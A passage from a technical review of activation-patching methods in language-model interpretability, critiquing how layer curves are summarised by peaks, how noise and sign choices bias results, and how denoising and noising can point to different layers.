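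Patching all positions also produced very large effects at layer 0, for both attention and MLP outputs. In this study, layer 0 is the model's first layer, not the embeddings as in the toy model. Its blocks work almost directly on the word embeddings, so their outputs at the goal tokens differ whenever the words differ. Copying the clean outputs into the corrupted run gives later layers a lot of information about which words were in the clean prompt. The researchers therefore attribute the peak to the difference in the input, not to an early judgement about time, and leave layer 0 out of their comparison.

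Any pair of prompts with different words can produce a peak at layer 0 when the patch covers those words. One could check for this by asking an unrelated question about the same two goals, such as whether they involve a family. If the effect peaks at layer 0 again, the peak comes from the words, not the task.

### Zero from one position, 96% from many

The set of positions made the greatest difference in a study of learning from examples. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five worked examples of a task followed by a new input. One task was to write a word in capitals, and another was to write it twice. They tried to switch the model from one task to another by inserting vectors averaged over ten prompts for the other task.

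When Cheng and Zhang replaced a single vector, transfer was 0%, whether they chose the last token of the examples or the first token of the new input (both at all 28 layers) or a separator token (at layer 14). Yet a probe on the last example token could identify the task with 100% accuracy from layer 4 on. When they replaced the vectors at all the example output tokens at layer 8, about 19 in total, the model wrote the new word in capitals instead of repeating it in 94% of 50 trials. When they replaced the vectors at all example tokens, it did so in 96%. They conclude that the model's representation of the task is distributed over the example outputs.

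The zeros are weaker evidence for this than they look. After a single replacement, at least four examples still demonstrate the old task, and changing one token in the text of such a prompt would hardly make the model switch either. The "no single position" result also covers only three positions, one of them tested at a single layer. The researchers did not test the last token of the prompt, where the model has to combine what it needs to answer.

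Part of the 96% transfer follows from the design. The example tokens come before the new input, so their vectors don't depend on it. If the vectors of all the example tokens came from a single prompt of the same length, inserting them before the first layer would be the same as typing the other task's examples in front of the new input. The model solves each task with 96 to 100% accuracy when given five examples, so transfer would be about that high regardless of how the model works internally.

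Patching only the outputs would have almost the same effect for this pair of tasks. Both tasks use ordinary words of four to eight letters as inputs, so only the outputs show which task it is. The 0% from patching the input tokens alone is therefore unsurprising.

On this reasoning, the curve should start near 100% and fall once the tokens of the new input have collected what they need from the examples. The measured curve for all example tokens is different:

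| Layer | 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer (%) | 5 | 15 | 96 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 5 |

The fall after layer 8 is what we would expect from a handoff. Another result from the study is consistent with this. Noise at the first token of the new input reduced accuracy by 53 to 100% in layers 0 to 14, but by at most 7% from layer 16. So information about the task seems to leave the examples first, and information about the new word seems to leave its own token a few layers later.

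The rise before layer 8 needs another explanation. Cheng and Zhang suggest that the model has not finished building its representation of the task. The averaging could also produce this rise. Near the input, averaging the vectors for ten different words gives a vector that doesn't represent any word. If the words also have different numbers of tokens, the same position can fall in different parts of the examples. By layer 8, the vectors from the ten prompts may share enough information, including the task, for their average to be usable.

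If that is the reason, layer 8 is only where averaging stops doing much harm, and the handoff happens in a later layer. The researchers found the best layer at about 30% of the depth in all four models, and they regard this as a general stage of processing in transformers. But they used averaged vectors throughout, so the agreement between models does not rule out averaging as the explanation.

The patch is not a copy of the donor prompt. It inserts averages that occur in no single run, and it still worked in 55% of trials when the researchers shuffled the vectors among the positions. Transfer averaged only 16.7% over all 56 combinations of tasks, and just seven combinations reached 50%. Typing the other task's examples should do much better than that, at least when both tasks take the same kind of input. In the best case, though, the patch reached 96%, which is about what the typed examples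 would achieve.

Cheng and Zhang ran controls with noise and with vectors from random sources, and both gave 0% transfer. These controls show that the inserted vectors have to come from the right task, but not whether the patch does more than supply that task's examples. A better control would use one donor prompt at a time, with the same inputs and the same number of tokens, and patch at every depth from the embeddings on. Patching at the embeddings must give the same result as typing out the examples. If transfer then stayed high through layer 4, the averaging would explain the low early values. If it dropped immediately after the embeddings and recovered at layer 8, that would support Cheng and Zhang's explanation.

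Replacing seven or fewer of the 19 output vectors gave at most 1% transfer, and replacing ten gave 10%. The researchers conclude that every output position contributes necessary information. A second control, which needs no patching, would be to change one, two, three or four of the five examples in the text and count how often the model switches task. If the model also keeps performing the old task until nearly all the examples have changed, the threshold in the patching results reflects how it handles contradictory examples and is not evidence of how many positions it needs to store a task.

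## What is lost when a layer curve is reduced to its highest point?

Cheng and Zhang summarised each of their curves by its best layer. For the curve in the table above, this loses little information, because transfer was far higher at layer 8 than at any other layer listed. Many layer curves have no such spike. When we patch the final position of the toy model, recovery rises to 1 at layer 4 and stays at 1, so layers 4, 5 and 6 share the maximum.

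The choice of peak layer is arbitrary where the curve is flat, and in noisy data it may reflect only the noise. Reporting only the peak also hides how many other layers have almost the same effect. If a patch can lower the score as well as raise it, the highest point may be the layer where the patch has the least effect.

### Ties and plateaus

Most numerical software returns the first of several equal maxima. In the toy model, patching the final position then gives layer 4, which happens to be the layer that moves the fact. Patching the source position, or both positions, gives layer 0, before any layer has run. Code that returned the last maximum would give layer 3 for the source position and layer 6 for the final position or both.

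Exact ties are rare in real measurements, but near ties cause the same problem. *It's How You Ask* (2026) examines how language models respond to wording associated with gender. The researchers patched each of a model's 28 layers on 1,034 pairs of prompts and used KL divergence to measure how much the output distribution changed. The five layers with the highest average divergence were 0, 3, 4, 7 and 6, with averages between 6.396 and 6.574. These averages differ by less than 3%, so their ranking provides very little information.

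The researchers note that the curve is nearly flat over layers 0 to 7. They also conclude that the strongest contributions are concentrated in those layers, although layer 22 still reaches 5.444, or 83% of the highest value. As further support, they cite a probe whose accuracy peaks at layer 5, but a peak at any of those eight nearly level layers would have seemed to support their conclusion.

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports a plateau along with each peak. It studies cases where a model names a former office holder even though it also knows the newer one. Adding a date to the question often brings out the newer name. The researchers copied the last token's vector from the dated question into the undated one, one layer at a time, and counted how often the model's preference switched to the newer name. The plateau is the unbroken run of layers whose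 switch rate is within 0.05 of the peak.

| Model | Number of layers | Peak layer | Switch rate at peak | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28 | 23 | 72.3% | 22–27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 23 | 85.1% | 22–27 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 30 | 82.4% | 18–31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 31 | 81.6% | 23–31 |

Mistral and Llama look almost identical when only their peaks are compared, but Mistral's plateau begins five layers earlier. All four plateaus extend to the last layer, as we would expect from last-token patches. Llama's peak is the last layer, where the patch replaces a finished next-token prediction. The lower edge of the plateau is more informative because it shows roughly when the last token carries enough information for the model to favor the newer name. That edge depends on the tolerance of 0.05, but the researchers found similar widths with 0.03 and 0.10. They describe the result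 as a region of the network rather than a single layer.

### A peak made of noise

Suppose an intervention has no effect at any layer of a 28-layer model, and every measured effect is independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest point would then average about 2.01. A value of 2 at a single layer, taken alone, would count as significant at the usual 5% level. At least one of the 28 layers would pass that test in 76% of such experiments.

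If a layer curve is only noise, and the noise is independent across layers, the peak is equally likely to fall at any layer. With layers numbered from 0 to 27, its average position is then 13.5, halfway through the network. If a researcher finds the peak separately for each of 100 prompts and averages the results, the standard error is only 0.8 layers, which would look like a precise finding that the relevant computation happens at mid-depth. Noise in neighbouring layers is usually correlated, which makes the first and last layers more likely to be the peak. But the average peak is still in the middle if the noise has the same pattern from either end of the network.

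A summary of depth therefore needs to be compared with the value expected by chance. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) makes this comparison for a method that scores attention heads by how selectively they respond to bias. This selectivity had been reported to be concentrated in late layers. Its centre of mass, the average layer number weighted by selectivity, was 11.72 in a Qwen model, where an even spread would give 13.5, and 13.67 in a Llama model, where an even spread would give 15.5. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.011 and 0.021).

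Selectivity was earlier than chance in seven of eight combinations of model, reference and labelling method, and none of the eight showed the reported late concentration. The researchers are rightly more confident that the late result fails to reproduce than that selectivity is early, since the early result depends on the choice of reference. A centre of mass uses the whole curve, but if the curve has equal humps at layers 4 and 24, its centre is layer 14, where there may be no selectivity.

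Selection also exaggerates the size of the effect at the peak. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for systems that try several changes and keep the one with the best score. It applies equally to choosing among layers. If the true effects and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner's expected overstatement is

(1 − h²) · σ · κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured effects across candidates, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal values as there are candidates, about 2.01 for 28 layers. Suppose real differences between layers have a standard deviation of 0.06 and noise has a standard deviation of 0.08. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of 0.10, and h² is 0.36. The peak will be about 0.20 above the average layer, but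 the true effect at the peak layer will be only about 0.07 above the average.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises each case by its maximum recovery over layers. The experiments used function vectors, directions that make a model perform a task when added to its residual stream. Nadaf extracted them from differently worded prompts and patched between runs steered with different vectors. Tasks on which steering worked well reached a recovery of 1.000 at specific layers in four or five of the six models. Two hard tasks had a recovery of 0 at every layer in five of the six. Nadaf concludes that the easy tasks are concentrated at specific layers.

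The zeros are stronger evidence than the perfect scores, because a maximum of 0 means that no layer scored above 0, while a perfect maximum can result from choosing the layer that did best by chance. Suppose the true recovery is 0.9 at each of ten layers, and the researcher tests 15 prompts per layer. Each layer then has a 21% chance of getting all 15 right. If errors were independent between layers, there would be a 90% chance of a perfect score in at least one of the ten. In practice, the same prompts tend to fail at neighbouring layers, which makes a perfect maximum less likely than that.

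Recovery averaged 0.10 to 0.30 over all cases and layers in Nadaf's models, so most combinations of case and layer failed. But that average combines easy and hard tasks. A separate curve for each easy task would show whether recovery was confined to a few layers.

### Labels based on a cutoff

Researchers sometimes classify an effect as "localised" or "distributed" instead of naming a peak. These labels account for the curve's width, but a cutoff between them can turn a small difference in the measurements into a large difference in the conclusion. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) contains such a case. The researchers taught language models separate skills, such as editing a name or a total in a record, by training a block of 20 input vectors for each. When two blocks were in the same prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the second edit in only 9.7% of cases, compared with 99.5% when the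 second skill was used alone.

The researchers then prevented the second block and all later tokens from attending to the first block. Doing this in every layer raised the rate by 89.3 points. Doing it in only the first third of the layers raised the rate by 43.7 points, in only the middle third by 4.3, and in only the last third by 0.5. They call an effect localised if one third achieves at least half of the full gain and each of the others achieves less than a quarter, and distributed if no third reaches half. The first third fell one point short of half the full gain (44.7 points), so they labelled the effect distributed.

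In the 0.5B model, the gains were 39.4, 7.2 and 0.2 points against a cutoff of 22.1, and the label was "localised". Yet in both models the first third had by far the largest effect. Of the 7B model's 18 combinations of second skill and training run, nine were localised in the first third, while in eight no third reached half. The researchers report no confidence intervals for these gains, so readers cannot tell whether the one-point margin would hold in another sample.

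The two models differ, but the labels don't show how. Blocking attention in the first third of the layers alone produced 89% of the full gain in the small model and 49% in the large one. In the large model, the gains from blocking each third separately add up to 48.5 points, while the full gain is 89.3, so about 41 points appeared only when the researchers blocked more than one third. One possible reason is that later layers can still read the first block when only the early layers are blocked. The models are also not fully comparable, because in the small one the researchers blocked attention only from the second block, not from later tokens. They note that almost all of the 48.5 points in the large model come from the first third, and that the labels describe where the intervention works, not where the failure begins.

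### Good news late, bad news early?

The sign of an effect matters a great deal in *Negative Before Positive*, a May 2026 study listed at the machine-learning conference ICML. It reports that language models process bad news in early layers and good news in middle to late ones. The study used 100 pairs of prompts for each kind of news, such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today" paired with a neutral sentence about receiving an email. The score measures how strongly the model favors words such as "congratulations" over words such as "noted".

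For each pair, the study patched activations from the news prompt into the neutral one and recorded the layer with the largest effect. In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the peaks lay at 53–66% of model depth for good news and at 14–27% for bad news. A Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another, gave p < 10⁻⁹.

The study's text describes replacing the residual stream at a layer, but its heatmaps show patches at single token positions. By definition, these two experiments imply different results. Let the gap g be the news prompt's score minus the neutral prompt's score, which is usually positive for good news and negative for bad news. Let e(L) be the patched score minus the neutral score.

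If the patch replaced the whole layer state, e(L) would equal g at every layer, by the identity derived earlier. The curve would be flat for both kinds of news, so the location of each peak would depend on arbitrary tie-breaking, which gives no reason for the two peaks to differ in depth. The largest effect would also equal the gap g for every prompt, so the correlation between effect and gap would be +1.

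The reported correlations are very different. *Do LLMs Actually Feel Happy For You?*, an earlier blog version that tested two models on 50 pairs per condition, gives −0.64 and −0.80 for bad news and 0.07 and 0.19 for good news. The later study describes the same pattern. Taking the absolute value of each effect would not explain these numbers either, because the correlation for good news would still be close to +1.

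So the study probably did not replace one whole state with another of the same length. Many of its prompts would not have allowed this. Among the published examples, a neutral sentence about a contract has 7 words, the good-news version has 9 and the bad-news version has 12. The corresponding sentences about a biopsy have 8, 7 and 11.

If the code matched tokens by position, counting from the start, it would have cut off the end of any news sentence longer than the neutral prompt. At late layers, the neutral prompt's last position would then receive a vector from the middle of the news sentence, where the model is predicting the sentence's next word rather than a reply. In these examples the mismatch is larger for bad news, so it could affect where the bad-news peak appears. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) patches only the last token of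 each prompt to avoid this kind of mismatch.

The heatmaps suggest that each patch was applied at a single position. If so, the choice of peak layer depends on whether "largest" takes account of the sign. For example, suppose a 28-layer model handles good and bad news in the same way. In layer 12, attention brings the news to the last token, and good news raises the score by 4 while bad news lowers it by 4. We patch the last token after each layer and assume that small random differences decide which layer is highest on a flat stretch of the curve.

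| | Effect in layers 0–11 | Effect in layers 12–27 | Average peak, signed effects | Average peak, absolute effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | 0 | +4 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Bad news | 0 | −4 | 5.5 | 19.5 |

With signed effects, the peak for good news is at 72% of the depth and the peak for bad news is at 20%, although the handoff is in layer 12 in both cases. With 100 prompts of each kind, a Mann–Whitney test would give p below 10⁻³³. A p-value that small can rule out chance as the cause of the difference, but it cannot show that the peaks measure what the researcher intended. The study also found the difference separately in prompts about academia and about personal life, which makes a topic-specific cause less likely. But an artefact of the sign would also appear in every topic.

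A signed maximum does not always produce this order. If we patched the tokens that carry the news, the effects would be large in early layers and fade later, so the maximum would fall early for good news and late for bad news. In either case, the maximum for bad news always marks the layer where the patch lowered the score least or happened to raise it. The maximum would also be misleading for whole-state patches if unequal lengths or a code error made their effects differ between layers.

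It is unclear whether the study took the maximum of signed or absolute effects. The blog version describes looking for layers where a patch shifts the output towards a positive response, and the later heatmaps use dark colours for effects that are "smaller or negative", which both suggest signed effects. But the correlations for bad news suggest absolute values, since the largest effects went with the most negative gaps. A signed maximum would produce this only if worse news also caused larger positive shifts at some layer. There appears to be no public code, later version or published reply that would settle the question. The study's steering test cannot settle it either, because it used layers already selected by the same method.

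If the study used absolute values, the difference in depth may be real, but the good-news peaks would still need to be compared with noise. The blog version places them at about 50% and 45% of the depth, where the average peak of a flat, noisy curve would fall. It also describes the effect of good news as spread across many layers. The later range of 53–66% is harder to explain by noise alone, at least at its upper end, because the average of 100 random peaks would usually be within three percentage points of 50%. Flat noise also wouldn't put the bad-news peaks at 14–27%.

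In *Emotion Geometry in LLMs*, Camporese reports that steering Qwen3-8B towards positive emotion worked only in layers 12 to 16, while steering towards negative emotion worked over a much wider range. In *Negative Before Positive*, by contrast, the effect was spread across more layers for good news, and a single layer dominated for bad news. Steering and patching measure different things, so these results don't directly contradict each other. Average layer curves for good and bad news would show much more than the peaks do.

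Plotting recovery, e(L)/g, would remove the problem with the sign. In the example above, recovery rises from 0 to 1 at layer 12 for both good and bad news. Dividing by the gap g magnifies noise for prompts where g is close to 0. In the blog version, 11 of the 50 bad-news prompts did not lower Llama's score at all. Dividing the average effect by the average gap is safer than averaging the individual ratios.

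### Curves, onsets and held-out data

The simplest alternative to reporting only the peak is to report the whole curve with a confidence interval at each layer. To test how stable the peak is, a researcher can resample the original prompts with replacement, recompute the entire curve and record the new peak. After a thousand repetitions, the recorded peaks might all fall at layers 14 and 15, or they might range from layer 5 to layer 20. Related prompts, such as variants of one template, should be sampled together. Otherwise near-copies are treated as independent evidence and the intervals are too narrow.

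Sometimes the question is at which layer an effect begins. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) studies how models retrieve information from a prompt, and its method required a layer just before the answer had been retrieved. The researchers patched every layer and chose the last one at which the patch did not yet carry over a finished answer. In Gemma-3 4B, this was layer 23. The change was abrupt, as retrieval still happened after a patch at layer 23 but was almost entirely complete by layer 24.

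In Gemma-4 2B, patching first had an effect at layer 19, the effect rose sharply at layer 24, and the answer was fully present from layer 30. Only every fifth layer in this model (4, 9, 14 and so on) can attend to the whole text, while the others attend to a limited window. Layers 19, 24 and 29 can all attend to the whole text, so the model's design partly determined where the curve could rise. The full scan shows this pattern, but a single onset layer would not.

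Onset rules have their own bias, which Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) measured on probe scores in *One Mistake, Three Layers*. A common rule reports the first of three consecutive layers whose scores all exceed a noise threshold. The researchers tested it on artificial curves with 65 stages and a weak signal that started at stage 20. When the noise in neighbouring stages had a correlation of 0.9, the rule reported stage 1. Random fluctuations last for several stages in such data, so three high values in a row are much weaker evidence than they seem.

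Requiring five consecutive stages gave the correct answer of 20, although the confidence interval still ran from stage 0 to 22. The researchers then checked the five-block and three-block rules on Boltz-1, a 48-block model that predicts protein structures. They shuffled the labels the probe had to learn, using the same shuffle at every depth so that neighbouring blocks stayed correlated. The five-block rule found a false onset in 4 to 7% of the shuffled curves, close to the intended 5%. The three-block rule found a false onset in 12 to 17% of them, and a one-block rule did so in about 70%.

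If the blocks had been independent, the three-block rule would have raised a false alarm in well under 1% of cases. The safe number of blocks therefore depends on how strongly neighbouring layers are correlated, and five is not safe for every model. For patching effects, a researcher could calibrate the rule by randomly reversing the sign of each prompt's entire curve, which removes any consistent effect but preserves the correlation between layers.

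A weak signal also crosses a fixed threshold later than a strong one. Suppose two effects both start at layer 10 and grow steadily until layer 20, where one reaches 1 and the other reaches 0.4. With a threshold of 0.2, the rule gives layer 12 for the first and layer 15 for the second. Someone comparing two tasks could easily mistake this difference in strength for a difference in timing.

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues therefore also report the first layer at which a curve has reached 90% of its total rise from the first layer's value. In the example, this is layer 19 for both effects. This measure was useful in Boltz-1, where the onset was 0 for all four groups of proteins because the probe could already find drug-binding sites after the first block. The 90% depths were 14, 15, 17 and 22. The group at 22 was also the latest with the other two sets of features, but the order of the other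 three groups changed, and the researchers do not interpret that order. The 90% depth still depends on the highest measured point, so noise at the peak can shift it.

When an experiment needs a single layer, for instance to intervene on, the researcher can choose it on one set of data and measure its effect on another. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, where they searched for internal states that a model can reuse for several later operations. They chose the layer on 2,280 validation episodes and fixed it before looking at the 3,020 test episodes. They kept all continuations of the same text in the same split, so near-copies could not carry the selection bias over into the test.

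Hossain and colleagues recomputed their switch rates using only questions about countries, companies and other bodies that they had set aside for testing. The rates held up at 86%, 87% and 82% in the three larger models. Qwen-2.5-1.5B's rate was 60%, compared with 72.3% on the full data. This drop could easily be due to chance, since there were only ten test cases.

Testing the chosen layer on separate data gives a fair estimate of its effect, but does not show that the layer stands out from the others. *When Skills Fail to Compose* also used patching to try to restore failed combinations of digit-editing skills. For each combination and training run, the best layer, position and source of activations were chosen on one set of inputs and tested on another. In the three smaller models, the chosen patch improved accuracy by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 cases.

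The second test was a search for one choice that would work for all cases in a model. The best common choice matched the individual one in only 4 of 39 cases and beat every control in only 7. This test used the logit difference for the first digit instead of the accuracy of the full answer, so the two success rates are not directly comparable. Still, the individual patches had passed a fair test on new inputs, and they did not identify a shared layer where the skills fail.

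## Why do restoring and corrupting activations point to different layers?

Most of the layer curves above come from patching in only one direction. Reversing the direction can move the effect to another layer, even with the same model, prompts and score. This happens because restoring activations (denoising) tests whether they are sufficient for a behaviour, while corrupting them (noising) tests whether they are necessary, and neither result implies the other.

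Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in its first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising the head, the neuron or the embedding of either word breaks the completion. Denoising the neuron restores it, because the neuron's clean value comes from a run that contained both words, but denoising the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that denoising identifies a cross-section of the mechanism, which all the relevant information passes through, while noising can identify every part.

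Both results depend on the contrast between the prompts, even when the model is the same. Suppose the corrupted prompt changes only "Nobel" and keeps "Peace". Denoising the head is now enough to restore "Prize", and noising the embedding of "Peace" has no effect because that embedding is the same in both runs. So denoising shows that a component is sufficient only in combination with everything the two prompts share, and noising can test whether a component is necessary only if its activation differs between them.

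When each prompt has its own definite answer, the label "clean" is arbitrary. Denoising with prompt X as the clean one is the same experiment as noising with prompt Y as the clean one. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, therefore calls denoising "the symmetric choice". The results can still depend on which prompt is treated as clean. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* patched MLP outputs at the last token, using the short-term and the long-term prompt as the clean one in turn. The effects of several layers depended on this choice, most strongly in layers 33 and 35, where the effects mostly concerned the word "short". But the asymmetry in the residual stream was already near its peak by layer 24, so the paper does not treat these two layers as its source.

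### A toy model with two heads

Our toy model had only one copying head, so the two directions agreed. Suppose it now has head A in layer 2 and head B in layer 4. Each copies the fact v from the source position to its own slot at the final position, and the MLP of layer 5 combines the two slots into the score. Each slot holds 1 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run. The MLP can combine them in three ways:

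- OR: it takes the larger number, so either head suffices.
- AND: it takes the smaller number, so the model needs both heads.
- ADDER: it takes the average, so each head contributes half.

If we denoise head A in the OR model, the slots hold 1 and −1, the score is 1, and recovery is complete. If we noise head A instead, the slots hold −1 and 1, and the score is still 1, so there is no loss. The table gives the results for all three models, and the results for head B are the same.

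| Arrangement | Share restored by denoising one head | Share lost by noising one head |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A researcher who only noised single heads would miss both heads of the OR model, and one who only denoised them would miss both heads of the AND model. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) explains this by the starting point. Noising starts with every input switched on, and switching off one input does not switch off an OR. Denoising starts with every input off, and switching on one does not switch on an AND. (Heimersheim and Nanda give the same logic, although their paragraph on the OR case twice has "denoising" where it should have "noising".)

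Real components rarely fit one of these types exactly, but we can measure which one they resemble. Split the state after some layer into a part S and the rest, and let r(S) be the recovery when S is clean and the rest is corrupted. Denoising S gives r(S). Noising S leaves only the rest clean, so the share lost is 1 − r(rest). Therefore

share restored by denoising S − share lost by noising S = r(S) + r(rest) − 1

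A positive difference means that S and the rest of the state can partly replace each other, as in an OR, while a negative one means that they partly depend on each other, as in an AND. In the first section's example, denoising S restored three quarters of the gap and noising it removed one eighth, so the difference is 0.625. Because noising S removed only one eighth, restoring the rest of the state without S would have restored seven eighths.

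Full-position patching leaves no position at the layer unpatched, so denoising is certain to fully restore the behavior, and noising to fully destroy it. Both curves are therefore flat across layers, and plotting both gives no more information than plotting one.

The formula also means that denoising one set of positions is the same run as noising all the others. Yan's last-token and other-token patches on Llama-3-8B therefore cover both directions. Their success rates added up to about 1 at every depth, so denoising and noising agree.

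*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports what looks like an OR among features for hypernymy, the relation of a word to a more general one, such as "dog" to "animal". Patching these features in was often sufficient to make a model predict the relation, while removing them had little effect. The researchers infer that many features encode hypernymy redundantly. The two tests used different scores, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable, but a separate test also supports redundancy. Reversing the word order lowered accuracy by 0.07 to 0.09 for hypernymy and by 0.24 to 0.29 for the opposite relation, whose features were both sufficient and necessary.

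### How the direction changes the apparent depth

The two heads are in different layers, so the direction of patching also affects where the handoff appears. The next table gives the share restored by denoising and the share lost by noising when we patch the residual stream at the source position.

| Arrangement | Direction | After layers 0–1 | After layers 2–3 | After layers 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
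| OR | Denoising | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | Noising | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | Denoising | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | Noising | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | Either | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the OR model, the denoising curve falls at layer 4, the last layer at which a restored fact can still reach the final position. The noising curve falls at layer 2, the first layer at which the final position has enough information without the source. In the AND model, the denoising curve falls at layer 2 and the noising curve at layer 4. Both heads copy the fact in every case, but someone who ran only one direction would report a single handoff, at layer 2 or layer 4 depending on the direction.

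At layer 0, before any layer has run, the source state passes both tests in all three models because every later layer recomputes its output from that state. So a state can be both sufficient and necessary without being where the model performs the computation. Sun and colleagues therefore describe this kind of patching as a way to find where signals become causally effective, which includes places that only route or gather them.

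Denoising component outputs can instead point to a later layer. In the "Nobel Peace Prize" model, denoising single components missed the head in the first layer and found only the neuron after it, where the two words were already combined. A researcher who used only denoising could therefore get an early layer from patching the residual stream at the source and a later one from patching components.

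### Searching in both directions

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this logic to build a method for finding a circuit, a small set of connections between components that accounts for a behaviour. Most such methods use only noising, which means they corrupt the signal on a connection and keep the connection if the output changes enough. For idealised gates, Chen and colleagues prove that noising finds all inputs to AND gates, denoising finds all inputs to OR gates, and either one finds all inputs to ADDER gates.

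Some noising searches do find one input of an OR gate. ACDC, for example, removes connections one at a time. Removing the first input it tests doesn't change the output, so ACDC discards that input, and the output then depends on the second. The search order therefore determines which input ACDC keeps and, in our OR model, whether the researcher would report layer 2 or layer 4.

Chen and colleagues ran both noising and denoising on GPT-2 Small and compared the circuits. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the output changed. Removing two AND connections changed the output about as much as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections changed it much more than removing one. Removing one OR connection had little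 effect, but this is weak confirmation, because OR connections are by definition those that noising did not find.

The labels also depend on the relative sizes of the two circuits. If the denoising circuit is much smaller, it will omit some ADDER connections, and the method will mislabel them as AND. The researchers therefore gave both circuits the same number of connections. They justify this with a misalignment score, but the score relies on the assumption that the gates respond to single and double removals as the theory predicts, so it is not an independent check.

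The main results compare circuits from the combined search with equally large ones from noising alone, on three tasks: choosing the right name, continuing a date and making a pronoun agree with its noun. The combined search had two advantages:

- Removing its circuit from the model did noticeably more damage, which suggests that the circuit left out fewer alternative routes. The difference was largest for EAP, a method that estimates effects from gradients and misses OR inputs altogether.
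- Its circuits varied less between 30 random restarts. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the name task, the average difference between two noising circuits exceeded that between two combined ones by 21.8 connections with ACDC and 89.6 with EdgePruning, a method that learns which connections to keep.

The combined circuits were generally no better at reproducing the model's output on their own, except with EAP. Circuits from denoising alone were worse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit is so far mainly theoretical.

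On the name task, the OR connections that ACDC found mostly came from components with the same function and usually linked nearby layers. The AND connections usually joined components with different functions. If alternative sources tend to be this close together, using only one direction might shift the apparent depth by just a few layers in this circuit. ADDER connections spanned the longest distances, but they can be found with either direction.

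### Swapping states between a base model and its fine-tuned version

*Represented but misread* compares the two directions on a change that fine-tuning made to a model. It inserts the fine-tuned model's states into the base model to test whether they are sufficient to produce the change, and the base model's states into the fine-tuned model to test whether the fine-tuned states are necessary for it. The score is d′, which measures how well a model's answers separate two classes. A value of 0 is chance, and a negative value means the answers tend to put the classes in the wrong order.

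In one task, the models judged whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Fine-tuning made the 32-layer model Apertus worse at this. The study combined the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of the other, which amounts to exchanging the whole layer state where they join:

| Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–32 | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | −0.23 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.31 |
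| Base | Fine-tuned | −0.27 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.73 |

Putting the first eight base layers into the fine-tuned model removed nearly all of the change, but putting the first eight fine-tuned layers into the base model produced only 16% of it. The full change appeared only with 16 fine-tuned layers (−0.70). This is close to a logical AND, because the change needs fine-tuned weights both in the first eight layers and above them. Testing only one direction would have given a narrower and misleading answer. For example, the first result alone would seem to place the change in the early layers.

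In a second task, the models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and fine-tuning greatly improved several of them. The study also exchanged states between the base and fine-tuned models at selected tokens. In OLMo 2, exchanging states at the statement's tokens gave similar layer profiles in both directions, with both peaking at layer 12. At that layer, inserting fine-tuned states into the base model produced 82% of the improvement, and inserting base states into the fine-tuned model removed about 60% of it. In Gemma 3 4B, the two directions gave different results. Inserting fine-tuned states never produced more than 19% of the improvement, but inserting base states at layers 11 and 14 lowered the fine-tuned model's d′ from 3.42 to 0.09 and 0.20, respectively.

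The Gemma result also looks like an AND, but the formula above does not apply to it because the later layers belong to whichever model receives the states. Perhaps the base model's later layers could not use the improved states. The Gemma base model assigned only about a fifth of its probability to the two permitted answers, which makes its d′ harder to interpret.

Some hybrids produced effects found in neither original model. When the task was to recognise AI-written textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a d′ of 0.43 and the fine-tuned one −0.04. With eight fine-tuned layers below base layers, d′ was −0.50, and with eight base layers below fine-tuned ones it was 0.59. Replacing only the first base layer with its fine-tuned version raised d′ to 0.73, although fine-tuning as a whole lowered it. The hybrids' differences from the base model are 198%, −34% and −64% of the total change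 from fine-tuning, so these percentages clearly don't measure how much of that change a group of layers contributes.

On the summary task, 6 of the 18 Apertus hybrids fell reliably outside the range of the two original models. On a control task about diverse facts, all 18 stayed within 0.02 of the originals' range, so combining layers does not damage the model in general. But the originals were far better than chance on the control task and close to chance on the summaries, where a small disturbance can reorder the answers. The author concludes that the early layers' weights are enough to carry the difference into another network, but this does not show that those layers compute it.

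### Early patches and late failures

In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) gave models school mathematics problems with typos, scanning errors and similar damage to the text. They selected problems that a model solved in the original version but failed in the damaged one. They then copied the clean state of one layer at a time into the damaged run and counted how many problems the model now solved. This worked best in layers 1 to 8 of Phi-3.5, which has 32 layers, and in layer 1 of Llama-3-8B.

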